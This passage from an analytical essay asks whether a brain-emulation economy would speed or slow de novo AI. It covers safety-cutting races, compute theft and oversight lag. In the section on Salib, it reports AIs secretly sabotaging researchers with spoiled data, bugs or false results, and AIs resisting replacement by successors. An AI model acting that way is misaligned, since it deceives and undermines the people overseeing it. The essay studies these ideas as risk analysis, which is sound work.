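Shared loyalty would also make secrets easier to keep. A reader of Dai's essay quotes Bostrom's remark that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. A superorganism would have much the same advantage. If rivals took ten months to copy the bookkeeping AI instead of a week, the AI would bring in $100 million in present value, easily covering the cost of the research. More clans would then pay for research, since they could no longer count on waiting to copy the winner.

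A leader that could keep its secret could also test its AI for longer without fear of theft. But its rivals would not know how far ahead it was, and might skip their own tests because they imagined it was about to finish. *The Age of Em* describes a sealed "safe" that could help. Two emulations, one from each side, would send copies into it to examine the evidence, and only a yes or no would come out. A clan could use this to convince a rival that its AI was months from completion without revealing the design. The rival would have to trust the hardware, and the answer would soon be out of date.

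In the economy Hanson expects, secrets might leak faster than they do now. Copies of the same engineer could work for competing laboratories and pass on a design in one conversation, and emulations would trust their clans more than people today trust their families. Firms would try to prevent leaks by letting clans buy shares in them and by relying on the clans' wish to protect their reputations. Where these measures failed, no laboratory would keep a lead for long, and firms would gain less by finishing first.

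A superorganism whose members stopped disagreeing would lose a check on dangerous projects. In a human firm, an engineer who thinks a system is dangerous can argue with her managers or go to a regulator. Copies who share one person's training and outlook would tend to overlook the same fault, and a very loyal copy who noticed it might keep quiet if the group wanted to continue. But if the original person was cautious, the whole group would stick to a decision to stop. Shulman recommends selecting and testing the first emulations for benevolence, since their character might shape everything that follows.

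Dai gives another reason for a superorganism to want de novo AI. An emulation clan has to choose between keeping everyone's values the same and giving each task to the person who does it best. Copies of one AI could probably specialise and still share the same aims. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a central AI that sends out specialised copies and later absorbs what they have learned. Hanson doubts emulations could do this. A clan that had grown as large as loyalty allowed might therefore see AI as its best way to keep growing. But it would be replacing workers whose loyalty it had tested for subjective centuries with a new kind of mind on which its tests might not work.

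### Altering emulations instead

A clan could avoid much of that risk by altering the minds it already had. Shulman imagines software changes that mimic drugs, brain surgery or different genes. Most would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but the clan could delete the failures and keep the few that worked better. He argues that rivals would then have to adopt even risky changes to cover their costs.

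Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, expects such changes to be drastic and almost immediate. In *Book Review*, he points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexual desire. Stimulants sharpen concentration, and their main drawbacks are addiction and harm to the body. These would matter less for an emulation, which has no body. Its controller could also limit the effect to one region of the brain and restore a backup if the mind went wrong. A worker whose thoughts wandered would get a higher dose. In Alexander's worst case, an employer controls the reward centres of its workers' brains so that they never want to think about anything except the task. Even if 99 per cent of people refused to work this way, employers could copy the rest.

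Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this underestimates how useful ordinary human habits are. Breaks make even motivated people more productive. People whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities, and workers who attend to their relationships often do better than those who focus only on the task. These habits evolved because they helped people compete, so he expects engineers to keep most of them and adapt them to new purposes. He uses Alexander as an example, since Alexander has a demanding job, also writes long essays, and would probably gain little from drugs that narrowed his focus.

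The evidence about breaks and friendships comes from people who work for years, but in *The Age of Em* Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, many on tasks that take a subjective hour. A copy that exists for an hour needs no holiday and has little use for office friendships. Alexander is more likely to be right about the short-lived copies, and Hanson about the longer-lived emulations who learn, manage and do research. An AI laboratory would probably employ both kinds, using heavily altered copies to run routine tests for researchers whose minds could still wander.

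Even a small improvement could pay well. A reader of Hanson's reply imagines an altered emulation that does the same work with 10 per cent less processing and pays 5 per cent of its wages to the researchers who developed it. In the bookkeeping example, they would receive about $5 million a month, and the altered workers would still be cheaper to employ. The reader thinks this income would last until someone developed a better emulation, or until rivals stole the altered file or found the same change. But a successful alteration might take only days to develop, while a new kind of AI could take months.

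This would draw money and engineers away from de novo AI and make AI harder to sell. If alterations reduce the hardware an emulation needs by 5 per cent each month, it will need 40 per cent less after ten months. An AI designed to use 10 per cent less hardware than the original emulation would then cost about 50 per cent more to run than the altered emulations.

The delay would last only while engineers kept finding useful changes to make to emulations. *The Age of Em* suggests that they might enlarge or shrink some brain regions, or weaken an interest in art, sex or parenting, but are unlikely to remove any major human ability completely. If the easy improvements ran out, firms would have more reason to invest in de novo AI.

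By then they might also know much more about how brains work. Alexander notes that brain research is slow today because opening a living brain is dangerous and governments restrict it. With emulations, researchers could disable a different part in each of a thousand copies and compare the results. At 1,000 times human speed, a month-long trial would take about 44 minutes. Such trials would show what each part contributes even if nobody understood how it worked.

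Engineers could use those results to replace the emulation piece by piece. If each week they swapped 5 per cent of the remaining brain model for software they had designed or trained, about a tenth of the original would be left after 45 weeks. The result would be closer to de novo AI than to the person it came from, even though each change would have looked like ordinary maintenance.

The gradual route has one clear safety advantage over building a new mind, since engineers can compare each version with the previous one and go back if something seems wrong. But small mistakes could accumulate. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of changing the emulation's values without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one such change over 45 steps is 36 per cent. Comparing the latest version with the original person would catch some of these changes, but the comparison would become harder as the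 two had less in common.

In a hard-AI world, alteration would probably delay de novo AI at first and later help to produce it, by attracting money for brain research that nobody would fund for AI alone. In a restrained world, the AI designs would be nearly finished, so lessons from altering brains would save little time. Alteration could still reduce the temptation to break the ban if legal emulations became almost as cheap as the forbidden AI. Lawmakers would also have to limit how much of a brain engineers may replace before the result counts as AI, and every firm that sold altered workers would want that limit set as high as possible.

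## Would rival states race to de novo AI?

If a government let engineers replace only part of a brain, its firms would be at a disadvantage against firms in countries with no limit. Shulman thinks such differences between countries would make regulation hard to maintain. He was writing about rules on emulations, but his argument also applies to a ban on de novo AI. If economies double every few weeks, a state that allows a more productive method could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Other governments might drop their rules to prevent this. If they didn't, the permissive state could spread its values as it grew, by war if necessary, and with a large enough lead it could disarm the other states.

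### Four weeks against five

Suppose two states start with equal economies. The permissive state's economy doubles every four weeks and the cautious state's every five. After six months, the permissive economy has grown 91-fold and the cautious one 37-fold, so the permissive state produces 71 per cent of their combined output. After a year, the two economies have grown 8,192-fold and 1,351-fold, and the permissive state produces 86 per cent.

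An economy that doubles in four weeks instead of five grows 25 per cent faster. The bookkeeping AI that needed 10 per cent less hardware let its owner grow 22 per cent faster, so a state that allowed AI might outgrow one that banned it by about this much if the AI could do nearly every job. How soon the gap would matter depends on how fast both economies grow. In each row below, the permissive state grows 25 per cent faster than the cautious one.

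| Doubling times of the two states | Permissive state's share after 6 months | Share after a year | Time to reach 71 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 weeks | 71% | 86% | 6 months |
| 4 and 5 months | 55% | 60% | 2.2 years |
| 12 and 15 months | 52% | 53% | 6.5 years |
| 24 and 30 months | 51% | 52% | 13 years |

The evidence on construction and energy supports a doubling time between four months and two years, so a cautious government would probably have years to respond. In a restrained world, somebody could finish de novo AI long before the difference in growth shifted the balance of power, so states there would be racing out of fear of the AI itself.

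A ban on AI also costs the cautious state little until somebody has the AI, because until then it pays only for enforcement. Shulman suggests that a state could staff its police with copies of one trusted emulation, perhaps one for each ordinary resident. If each machine earns $2 an hour from work and uses $1 of energy and cooling, a state with half its machines on police duty earns an average of $1 per machine, which only covers its running costs, so it can't grow. With one machine in 20 on police duty, the state would grow 10 per cent more slowly than a rival without a ban. If the two started at the same size and the rival doubled every four weeks, the rival would have 71 per cent of their combined output after a year. If it were enough to watch AI laboratories and large computing centres, one machine in 200 might do, and the rival would have only 52 per cent.

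Emulations who disliked a rule could leave the country as fast as a network could carry their files. Their computers would stay behind, and hardware is scarcer than workers in this economy, so the cautious state would keep most of its existing capacity. New investment would tend to go elsewhere, but the cautious state's residents could buy shares in the permissive state's firms. If the residents of each state owned half of the other's economy from the start, they would still be equally rich after a year of unequal growth. But the additional machines would be in the permissive state, which could seize them or use them to build weapons.

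### A war that kills 90 per cent of the winners

Shulman also thinks that some states in an emulation economy might be much more willing to fight. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by emulations who each want to survive. Either could completely destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Each of the individual emulations would therefore face a 90 per cent chance of death if their state attacked. Superorganisms routinely delete and replace their members, so the loss would be no worse for them than usual, and they could restore their numbers as they built new hardware.

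An economy cut to a tenth of its original size needs 3.3 doublings to recover, which takes a little over three months if it doubles every month and more than three years if it doubles every year. Shulman expects the winner to rebuild with the spoils of war, but an attack that completely destroyed the other power might leave few computers to seize. A third power that stayed out of the war would be ten times as large as the winner, and would keep that advantage if both grew at the same rate. Even a state that didn't mind the deaths would therefore have a strong reason not to attack if it had more than one serious rival.

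The two populations also differ less than Shulman suggests. Emulations who want to survive could store backups in safe places. Most of them would then survive an attack, though they would lose some memories and wait a long time for hardware, so they might accept risks that biological humans would refuse.

AI could provoke such an attack because a state about to lose the race might see no other way to stop its rival. Bostrom describes this danger in *Superintelligence*. The front-runner might foresee the attack and strike first, and even a limited strike on an AI project might start a larger war. A state that feared attack would hide its project, which would leave its rivals guessing how close it was to finishing.

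### A model of the race

Most of the harm from a race could come from cuts to safety work, without any war. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study how far n teams competing to build the first AI would cut safety. Each team has a random capability, c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

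A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. They start with the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, because a team may know exactly what staff and computers it has without knowing how hard AI is to build. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing to a rival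 is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because it might have won anyway and its AI is now slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ / (en)

so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, the teams take every precaution.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x / (en − e + 1)

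up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk, though the most capable team still wins.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. If it accepts defeat, it gets s(1 − e). The leader therefore lowers its own safety until overtaking no longer pays, which happens at

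s = Δ / e

again up to a maximum of 1. These percentages for the chance of disaster follow from the paper's formulas:

| Teams | Maximum capability μ | Enmity e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
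| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Higher enmity always raises the risk, and a larger μ always lowers it. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

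Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. But at full enmity, the extra knowledge never makes the race safer and usually makes it more dangerous.

The percentages are useful for comparison but not as forecasts, because the model assumes that an AI built without precautions always causes a disaster. The model also leaves out theft and war, and it assumes that one team wins everything, which fits a restrained world better than a hard-AI world where AI takes over jobs one at a time.

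### What emulations would change

**Capability.** One way to estimate μ is to take the number of days over which the teams' possible finishing dates are spread and divide it by the number of days full precautions would take. The safety check in the earlier example took 51 days. If two bitter rivals could each finish at any time within a 102-day range, μ is 2 and the chance of disaster is between 33 and 42 per cent, provided each knows at least its own capability. If the range is only ten days, μ is about 0.2 and the chance is about 93 per cent.

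Faster thinking shortens both research and safety analysis, so by itself it need not change μ. The effect depends on how much of each has to wait for something slow. If emulations could finish an AI mainly by thinking, but checking it still took physical tests and human officials, μ would fall. μ would probably be low in a restrained world, where little research is left and states would all finish at about the same time. That seems the safest of these predictions. In a hard-AI world, states might find the missing idea months apart, which would raise μ. Copying could narrow the differences in talent between states, since the best clans are only a few per cent apart, while unequal growth could widen the differences in hardware. Which effect would be larger is guesswork.

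Emulation could increase the number of teams, because a state could start an AI project with a few good scans and enough computers, without a large class of trained scientists. But the computers would be expensive, and fast-growing states would end up with most of them, so there might be many projects soon after emulation spreads and fewer later. In a restrained world, the early period matters most, since any of those projects could finish quickly. Governments could also reduce the number of projects by merging them, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend.

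**Enmity.** If the economy doubles every month, coming second could leave a state permanently weak, so its government might see little difference between a rival's success and a disaster. The loser would be left with more if growth were slower. A state run by one superorganism might also have little in common with a state run by another. But the same clans could live and work in many countries, and investors could own shares across borders. Bostrom recommends such cross-investment because teams with a stake in each other's success have less to lose by coming second. Nobody knows whether emulations would feel more loyal to a clan or to a country, so enmity between states could rise or fall.

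**Information.** In a hard-AI world, nobody would know how far off success was, which resembles the safest case in the model. In a restrained world, developers would know roughly how much work remained and could judge their own chances. They might also learn about their rivals' progress from copies of the same engineer working on both sides, or from the sealed "safe" that lets rivals check each other's claims. In the model, this knowledge is dangerous on average if enmity is high, but it can help in particular cases. A leader can take full precautions if it learns that its rival is far behind, but will cut them if it learns that the rival is close. A state that was far behind would therefore have reason to reveal it, but few governments would want to advertise their weakness.

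### How long could the front-runner wait?

In the model's last case, the leader takes every precaution if the gap Δ is at least as large as the enmity. Bostrom argues in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* that emulations could produce a large gap. Suppose one project develops emulations six months before its rivals. If the emulations are cooperative, patient and concerned with safety, and run at 100,000 times human speed, they have 50,000 subjective years to work out how to control AI before other emulations can compete with them. If the project used those six months to take charge of the world, it could give its researchers as much time as they wanted.

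In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon makes a similar calculation using the atomic bomb, which the United States built four years before any other country. At 1,000 times human speed, a four-year lead would give emulations 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. But Salamon doesn't think the world could stay in that condition because, unless research somehow stopped, emulations could design AI faster than humans could.

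Both calculations depend on emulations running very fast. On 2026 hardware, a single mind at Bostrom's speed would draw 1.5 to 6 terawatts, while all of humanity uses about 20. If the first emulations ran at human speed, a six-month lead would give each of them six months of subjective time, though the project could still run many copies.

A sudden arrival would therefore make a lead most valuable, and it is also what worries Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because processors would be slower and its effects more gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. A gradual start with many emulations would help other states adjust, but it would also help them catch up. Bostrom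 expects a slower transition to make several competing powers more likely. *Superintelligence 27* questions whether emulations would arrive more gradually than AI, because an almost complete brain model may be of little use, and the last correction may then turn every stored scan into a worker.

The lead also might not be peaceful or safe. Bostrom's example depends on the first emulations' character and on their employers' willingness to let them wait. In the same chapter he warns that a race to build emulations could create a new race that makes the second transition harder to control. A project that won by cutting corners on emulation would have the same managers and habits when it turned to AI.

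### When fast growth preserves a lead

Suppose a state with a fifth of the world's output gets emulations first and its economy immediately starts doubling every month, while the rest of the world barely grows. After six months it produces 94 per cent of world output. If its economy doubles only once a year, it produces 26 per cent by then. If the others then get emulations too and grow at the same rate as the leader, the leader keeps its share.

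If spies copy the scanning method and cell models after one month, while the leader's economy is still doubling every month, the leader ends up with 33 per cent of world output. If they do it after two months, the leader ends up with 50 per cent, and after three months 67 per cent. A theft in the first few weeks therefore removes most of the advantage. Fast growth preserves a lead that has already lasted for several doublings, because the thief still lacks the factories and computers. These figures exaggerate how quickly growth would start, since even the leader would need time to build machinery, and that gives spies longer to work.

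The same applies to de novo AI, except that a thief with suitable hardware could use a small stolen file at once, and an economy full of emulations would have plenty of that hardware. A state that stole a nearly finished AI could skip years of research and perhaps release it before the leader, whose remaining work was mostly safety checks. Good security therefore gives the leader more time to be careful. A leader that doubted its security would have to choose between hurrying and moving the project to computers with no outside connection, where it would progress more slowly.

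To Eckersley and Sandberg, emulation seems comparatively safe if computer owners can enforce their property rights in CPU cycles, the steps of computation a processor carries out. If cycles are easy to steal, they think emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. In an emulation economy, a stolen computer that today might send spam or mine cryptocurrency could run a soldier, a spy or an AI researcher, who could then help break into other computers. Salamon thinks a single clan might take over by hacking as well as by economic means.

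Suppose two equal states grow at the same rate, but one takes control of 1 per cent of the other's machines every day. The victim's share of the total falls from 50 to 37 per cent in a month and to 20 per cent in three months. Slower growth in both states wouldn't protect the victim, because its share depends only on the rate of theft. A state losing machines this way might bomb its rival, since it would soon lose the means to fight.

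Such theft is more likely if attackers have the advantage over defenders. Schneier, in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, explains that attack is generally easier on the internet because modern networks are complex and an attacker can choose the time and method, while the defender has to guard against everything. He adds that the balance is more even between states, whose cyberattacks do not come without warning. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI might affect conflict between attackers and defenders, and finds no single answer to which side it would favour.

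Fast emulations defending a fixed program could spend subjective centuries searching it for flaws, and might eventually find nearly all of them. But their employers would be writing new programs just as quickly, and an attacker needs only one flaw. Software that changed rarely, such as the system that controls who may run a copy of an emulation, could become very secure, while ordinary business software stayed weak. Owners might also be slow to replace hardware with built-in flaws, because new chips must be physically manufactured, however fast the emulations think.

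Eckersley and Sandberg think publishing emulation technology would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be made secure. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous. They tentatively favour open research because they see some reason to think security is possible. Publishing emulation methods would shorten the front-runner's lead, which Bostrom hoped would allow careful work on AI, but it would also make it harder for one clan or state to dominate everyone else. Governments would have to choose between openness and secrecy before they knew what kind of front-runner they had. Openness looks better if the front-runner is reckless or unknown, but worse if it is careful and can keep its secrets.

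### When firms think faster than governments

Biological humans might keep control of their governments even after firms had handed most work to emulations. If a legislature took a year to pass a law, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 1,000 subjective years for it. Even an emergency meeting held a day after a warning would come 2.7 subjective years later for the firms' emulations.

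In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought expects AI to force decisions much faster than human institutions can make them, leaving no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. An emulation economy could cause the same problem before de novo AI existed. The small secret group from the earlier example might finish its AI in two months, so human inspectors who visited every three months could arrive too late to stop it.

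Emulated inspectors could keep up, including the joint teams of copies that Shulman proposes for checking rival states' territory under a treaty. Emulated diplomats could fit six months of negotiation into about four and a half hours. Speed might also prevent some wars, because emulated officers would have a subjective week to check a missile warning that left human leaders ten minutes to respond. They would have no such advantage against a cyberattack by other fast emulations.

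Governments would therefore be under pressure to let emulated officials make decisions, and a state that refused might react too late to rivals that had agreed. Voters would find those officials hard to supervise. An official running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a four-year term as 4,000 years, or would be replaced during it by many successors whom no voter had heard of. The officials might also belong to the same clans as the managers they regulated.

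A government could instead limit how fast firms run their emulations. If Hanson is right that running costs rise in proportion to speed, a speed limit would reduce total output less than it might seem, since farms, factories and most services could use more workers in place of faster ones. The largest losses would be in work where each step depends on the previous one, which includes much AI research, so the limit would slow AI while reducing growth only modestly. But a rival without a limit could still finish its AI first, and to enforce a limit on other states, a government would have to measure how fast minds were running inside their computers.

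## Would emulations have reasons of their own to hold back?

Governments could more easily enforce a ban or a speed limit if the emulations supported it. Engineers who feared de novo AI could refuse to build it and report those who did. Many would have reason to fear it, because an AI that did their work for less money would take away the income that pays for their hardware. But the emulations with the most to lose may have little influence over these decisions, and more powerful emulations may expect to benefit from de novo AI.

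### Who gains and who loses

In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes disagreed about who would need help in a world of emulations. Hughes wanted to redistribute wealth so that people stayed roughly equal. Hanson replied that people could be human or emulated, rich or poor, and copied rarely or often. That makes eight classes, and he didn't think it obvious which were the deserving poor. A much-copied emulation has little money of her own but belongs to a clan that is rich in copies. AI complicates this further, because she could lose her wages to it while also profiting from it as part-owner of a machine.

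| Group | What de novo AI would mean for it | Power to decide | Likely preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulations who live on wages | They could no longer pay for the hardware they run on | Little, except for those who do the research | Delay, or a guaranteed retirement first |
| Clans with capital | Their members lose work, but their machines earn more | Large, since they own firms and supply the researchers | Haste if they would own the AI, delay if a rival would |
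| Retired emulations | Their savings grow, unless the AI ignores property rights | Some, as savers and perhaps as voters | Caution |
| Human investors | The same as for retired emulations | Large on paper, but slow to use | Caution, since they are getting rich without it |
| Governments | More power if they get it first, much less if they come second or lose control of it | Large, since they can ban, tax or fund it | Caution until a rival gets close |

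The clans' choice is the hardest to predict. Workers on subsistence wages leave their clan no surplus, so a clan that replaces them with a cheaper AI loses no money and its machines earn more than before, but it loses its members. A clan will want the AI if it cares mainly about wealth, but not if it cares about its members' lives.

Human investors might have the final say for a while. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), a colleague of Hanson's, sees little reason to think humans would lose the control they start with. He compares them to the majority shareholders of General Motors, who don't have to assemble the cars themselves. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson agrees that humans could own most of the emulation economy for a time and direct its spare resources.

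How long this lasts depends on how much humans save. Suppose they start with 90 per cent of all capital and clans own the rest. Capital doubles every month if its owners reinvest all their returns, as the clans do. Humans who consume a tenth of their returns still own 80 per cent after a year and 63 per cent after two. If they consume half, they own only 12 per cent after a year.

### Fear of being replaced

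An emulation would keep the fears and attachments of the person it came from, and competition might strengthen the wish to live. Hanson expected falling wages to favour people who "value life even when life is hard", since others would refuse to make copies at those wages. The typical worker would then badly want to go on existing, which would give her a strong reason to oppose an AI that made her too expensive to keep running.

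An emulation might expect to retire before de novo AI arrived, however. Hanson told MIT IDE that a longer-lived emulation would work for perhaps a subjective century and then retire to a slower speed. At 1,000 times human speed, such a career lasts about five calendar weeks. If de novo AI is ten months away, that is 830 subjective years, or more than eight careers. In a restrained world where emulations could finish the AI in ten days, it would arrive within 28 subjective years and interrupt most careers. Emulations would therefore fear losing their jobs most where the AI was nearly built.

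Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson doesn't expect the short-lived copies, who would do most of the work, to resist when they are due to end. A copy that will end this afternoon loses nothing if AI arrives next week, though the longer-lived emulation it came from might lose something.

Retired emulations would feel the effects longest. One running at human speed would experience only ten months before the AI arrived, so it would come early in her retirement. Hanson said that retired emulations and humans would both care greatly about what came after the emulation era.

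Retirement would also be cheap enough to weaken workers' opposition. If running costs rise in proportion to speed, an emulation at human speed costs a thousandth as much as one at 1,000 times human speed. A worker who saved 1 per cent of one month's income could pay for ten months of retirement. If the emulations in the bookkeeping example ran at 1,000 times human speed, running them all at human speed instead would cost $100,000 a month, or 1 per cent of what the AI saves. Storage would cost extra, and that cost would not fall with speed, because a slow mind has as many synapses as a fast one.

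Somebody would have to make the AI's owners or customers pay. In 1994 Hanson recommended that politicians tax emulations and their copies instead of forbidding them, and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. Politicians could tax AI in the same way. Hughes preferred a basic income for everyone. He also wanted strong regulation to slow the change if the economy began doubling every couple of weeks.

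A guaranteed retirement would remove the objection to an AI that obeyed the law, but it would give emulations more to fear from a lawless one. Hanson hopes that emulations would spare retired humans because both groups would depend on the same courts, banks and governments, and because retired emulations would be vulnerable in similar ways. A de novo AI might never expect to retire and might have no retired friends or relatives. Before a firm put such an AI to work, anyone with a pension would therefore want good evidence that it would respect property, so even well-insured emulations would have a reason to demand long testing.

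### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) makes a similar case about AI systems. Salib argues that a more capable successor with different goals would threaten the AI that made it, just as it would threaten humans, because the two AIs would compete for resources and the successor would probably win. Many accounts of AI risk instead assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

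Giving the successor the same training target does not solve the problem, because an AI may learn to want something other than what its training rewarded. Salib imagines an AI that is rewarded for making paper clips and comes to value bending metal. It trains a better AI on the same rewards, but the new one discovers that casting is faster and comes to value that instead. The successor is better at making paper clips but a disaster by the first AI's values. The first AI can't copy its real goal into the successor either, because that goal is spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

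Whether an AI would hold back depends on which of three abilities it gains first: improving itself, seeing the danger of doing so, or making a successor share its goals, which researchers call alignment. Salib thinks seeing the danger is easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and alignment is hardest, since nobody has managed it. If he is right, an AI would understand the danger before it could align a successor. He predicts that, if the decision is left to the AIs, progress will pause at roughly human level until somebody solves alignment.

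Emulations fit the first part of this argument better than AI systems do. An emulation of an educated adult can see the danger on its first day, so the argument doesn't depend on the order in which abilities appear. It couldn't copy its values into a new AI, because they are as hard to read in a brain model as in any other large network. Salib also argues that existing AIs have their own reason to hold back, because humans will probably stop running old versions once they have better ones. Emulations who live on wages would face the same prospect.

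However, emulations are human minds, and humans have seen this danger and kept going. Salib himself points to the arms race among human developers. He also notes that an emulation running at very high speed would almost inevitably become quite different from the person it came from. Clans that sped up, retrained and altered their members would already be taking a milder form of the risk that the AI in his argument refuses to take.

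Even the basic incentive to hold back is in dispute. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with whatever one wants. A clan would have the same reason to build a smarter AI, since a successful one could help it do almost everything else. Salib's argument is strongest when the maker can't tell whether the attempt will succeed. As clans became more confident in their tests, justifiably or not, they would have less reason to wait.

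Salib says in a note that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that perfectly shared its priorities. Members of a superorganism already think this way about one another. They would want proof that a de novo AI shared the group's aims, but they wouldn't mind being deleted. Self-concerned emulations might oppose even a perfectly aligned AI if nobody had arranged their retirement.

Salib thinks AIs could agree to hold back more easily than humans can, because they might show one another their code, an exact copy could predict what its twin would do, and there might be very few AIs at first. Emulations copied within one clan could also predict one another, but different clans would lack this advantage. Reading an emulation's intentions from its brain model would be about as hard as reading an AI's.

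The number of parties matters a great deal. Salib suggests that AI development may resemble what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which everyone does best if all hold back, but nobody wants to be the only one who does. Suppose a clan values its future at 100 if nobody builds de novo AI, at 40 if it joins the race and at 20 if it holds back while someone else builds it. If q is the chance that somebody else builds it, holding back is worth

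100(1 − q) + 20q

which is more than 40 as long as q is below 75 per cent. With five rivals acting independently, the clan holds back unless it thinks each has more than a 24 per cent chance of building the AI. With 999 rivals, it gives up once it puts that chance at about one in 700. An economy of 1,000 clans could therefore contain almost nobody who wanted AI and still race to build it, because each clan doubted a few of the others.

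Shulman thinks that emulations would probably try to set up a worldwide authority if they could, to escape competition that might strip away everything they valued. He also proposed joint inspection teams for treaties on dangerous technology in general. Each clan would supply some of the inspectors, who could send only short, public messages and would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so that they couldn't carry secrets home. A clan that didn't trust its rivals could then hold back because it could check on them.

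Salib also imagines AIs that secretly obstruct human researchers by spoiling data, adding bugs or producing false results. Emulated engineers would be well placed to do this, since they would do nearly all the research. But their employer could stage loyalty tests and replace a suspected saboteur with a copy saved before she began to have doubts.

### Owners choose whom to copy

The emulated researchers' wishes matter less if somebody else owns the researchers. Gizmodo quotes Hanson as saying that supply and demand can predict the price of labour but not who owns it, so economics alone doesn't settle whether emulations would be slaves.

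Caplan thinks most emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". In his view, most humans would feel little sympathy for software, and the law would reflect that. Humans would choose which brains to copy and the conditions the copies woke up to. Owners would favour docile people because, as he wrote in an earlier post, they cost less to control than workers who need threats. An owner could also find out exactly how much a worker could do by offering a few dozen copies life-or-death rewards, then demand their best results from all later copies.

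Hanson doubts that fear would produce good research. In his reply he argued that threats of pain help only with routine physical work and don't motivate the few hundred most productive people alive. Caplan answered that those people are free to quit, and cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of death and produced a bomb quickly. But the Americans, whose civilian scientists could resign, had built one four years earlier, so the example is weak evidence that terror makes research faster. It does show that frightened scientists can finish a dangerous project, as the free American scientists also did.

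Terror could also make a finished AI less safe, because an engineer who expects punishment for missing a deadline has good reason to hide a fault.

Extreme docility is the less convincing part of Caplan's case. Hanson points out that workers have varied widely in the past while remaining recognisably human. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and employees in rich countries now accept being ranked and given orders far more than most foragers or farmers would have. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson looked for docility in the standard personality scales and found it most strongly associated with neuroticism, which makes people less productive, and less strongly with agreeableness, which may help. Hansen (2016) objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of Hanson's statements about historical slavery are wrong and others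 open to dispute, but the personality findings don't depend on that history.

Employers who selected for output would therefore avoid the most anxious people. That might give them better workers, but it would also exclude many of the people most inclined to worry about AI.

Hanson thinks the first emulations would have some bargaining power because the first scans would destroy the brain. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he argues that either the people scanned expect decent treatment or somebody kills them against their will. In *Imagine A Mars Boom*, he compares becoming an emulation to a one-way trip and describes rival organisations trying to recruit a thousand or fewer of the most productive humans. People willing to make that trip are probably bolder than most, though some might volunteer because they were already dying. If bold volunteers founded the clans, the emulation population would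 start out less cautious than humans in general. These emulations could demand good treatment and still be eager to build AI.

Caplan told Hanson that his whole analysis depended on which people get copied, and that no simple standard theory covers this. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson thought docility made little difference to most of his book. It makes more difference to an AI project, where a single willing engineer may be enough. If 99 of the 100 best human AI researchers refused to work on a project today, it would lose nearly all its talent. An emulation laboratory could make 10,000 copies of the one who agreed. The research might go more slowly with so little variety, but it wouldn't stop because the other 99 refused.

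That would leave the human owners to supply the caution. They would have good reason to, since Caplan expects them to be fabulously rich and safe without any further invention, but they would be poor supervisors. In a comment on Caplan's post, McCluskey pointed out that if an owner checked on his workers once a day, three or four years would pass for them between checks. He compared the workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Top managers would get through far more work between checks, and he expected firms that gave them more freedom to outcompete firms under close human control. A cautious owner might not learn about an AI project until the firm had finished it.

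### Small chances over many generations

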